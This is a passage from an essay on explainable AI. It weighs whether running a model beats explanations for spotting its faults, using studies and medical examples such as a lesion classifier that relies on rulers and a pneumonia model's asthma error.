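The studies provide much less support for his claim that running the model is sufficient, because few of them tested that claim. The students in Hase and Bansal's study saw 16 examples and couldn't choose new ones. In a fair test, one group could run the model as often as they liked and another group would get explanations, and researchers would then compare how well each group recognised the model's mistakes.

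The work by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest. They had one model predict what another would do on an edited prompt, then checked the predictions by running the other model on that prompt. No tool for examining the other model's internals helped with the predictions. They point out that anyone with access to the model could just run the edited prompt. Running a model is clearly better than an explanation for answering a specific question about what it will do.

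But someone has to think of running the test. A hospital can discover that the ruler version relies on rulers by editing them out of photographs, but it might never try that unless an explanation or a suspicious doctor had drawn attention to the rulers. Shen admits that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and help when the contract is vague. This is a large concession in practice, because hospitals have limited time and can't list every condition they will meet.

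Running a model also shows only its answers. To find out whether they are right, a hospital needs biopsies or some other independent check, and photographs like those it will receive in future. Shen accounts for this by allowing tests on any task and any data, but the hospital may have neither the independent check nor the photographs. Running the model is therefore sufficient only for someone who can get both.

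His claim that running the model is necessary seems right if it means that somebody must have run it, but too strong if it means that every user must. Most doctors will never test the lesion software on thousands of photographs, and can reasonably rely on a hospital or regulator that has done so. They need an honest report of the results, which is more useful to them than unlimited access they have no time to use.

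### Short experiments and experts at work

Most of the human participants in these experiments were students or paid members of the public doing short, unfamiliar tasks where a wrong answer had little effect on them. A dermatologist has years of training, may face legal consequences for a mistake and knows that the patient could die. She might recognise a bad explanation that a student would accept, and she has more reason to check it.

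Experience with a system could also make matters worse. An experiment lasts about an hour, but a doctor may use the same software every day for years. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that people have to think critically about explanations to benefit from them, but that trusting a system means no longer questioning it. If that is right, a doctor who has come to trust the software may stop looking at the explanations, however good they are.

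Experiments also tend to include many mistakes by the AI system, because researchers couldn't otherwise study how people respond to them. Suppose the sealed version makes one mistake in 500 photographs. A participant who sees 50 photographs would probably see no mistakes, so the researchers would have to add some. A doctor who sees 20 photographs a day might encounter a mistake only once every five weeks. Someone who catches most mistakes when they make up a fifth of the cases may be much less alert when they are that rare.

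Short experiments can't show how people learn from results, because participants usually finish before they have seen enough outcomes to know where a system fails. A doctor who gets biopsy results can gradually learn that her diagnostic software is bad at moles on the palm, with or without explanations. Explanations might speed up that learning or distract her from it, and a test of 30 separate decisions can't show which.

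Finally, most of these experiments test whether an explanation helps someone with one case at a time, but an engineer may need to find a fault only once. When doctors learned that a pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, they could object to the whole model before anyone used it on a patient. An explanation that revealed a mistake like that could be valuable even if it had no effect on 99 of 100 individual decisions. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to give developers or hospital inspectors faulty models and count how many faults they found with and without explanations.
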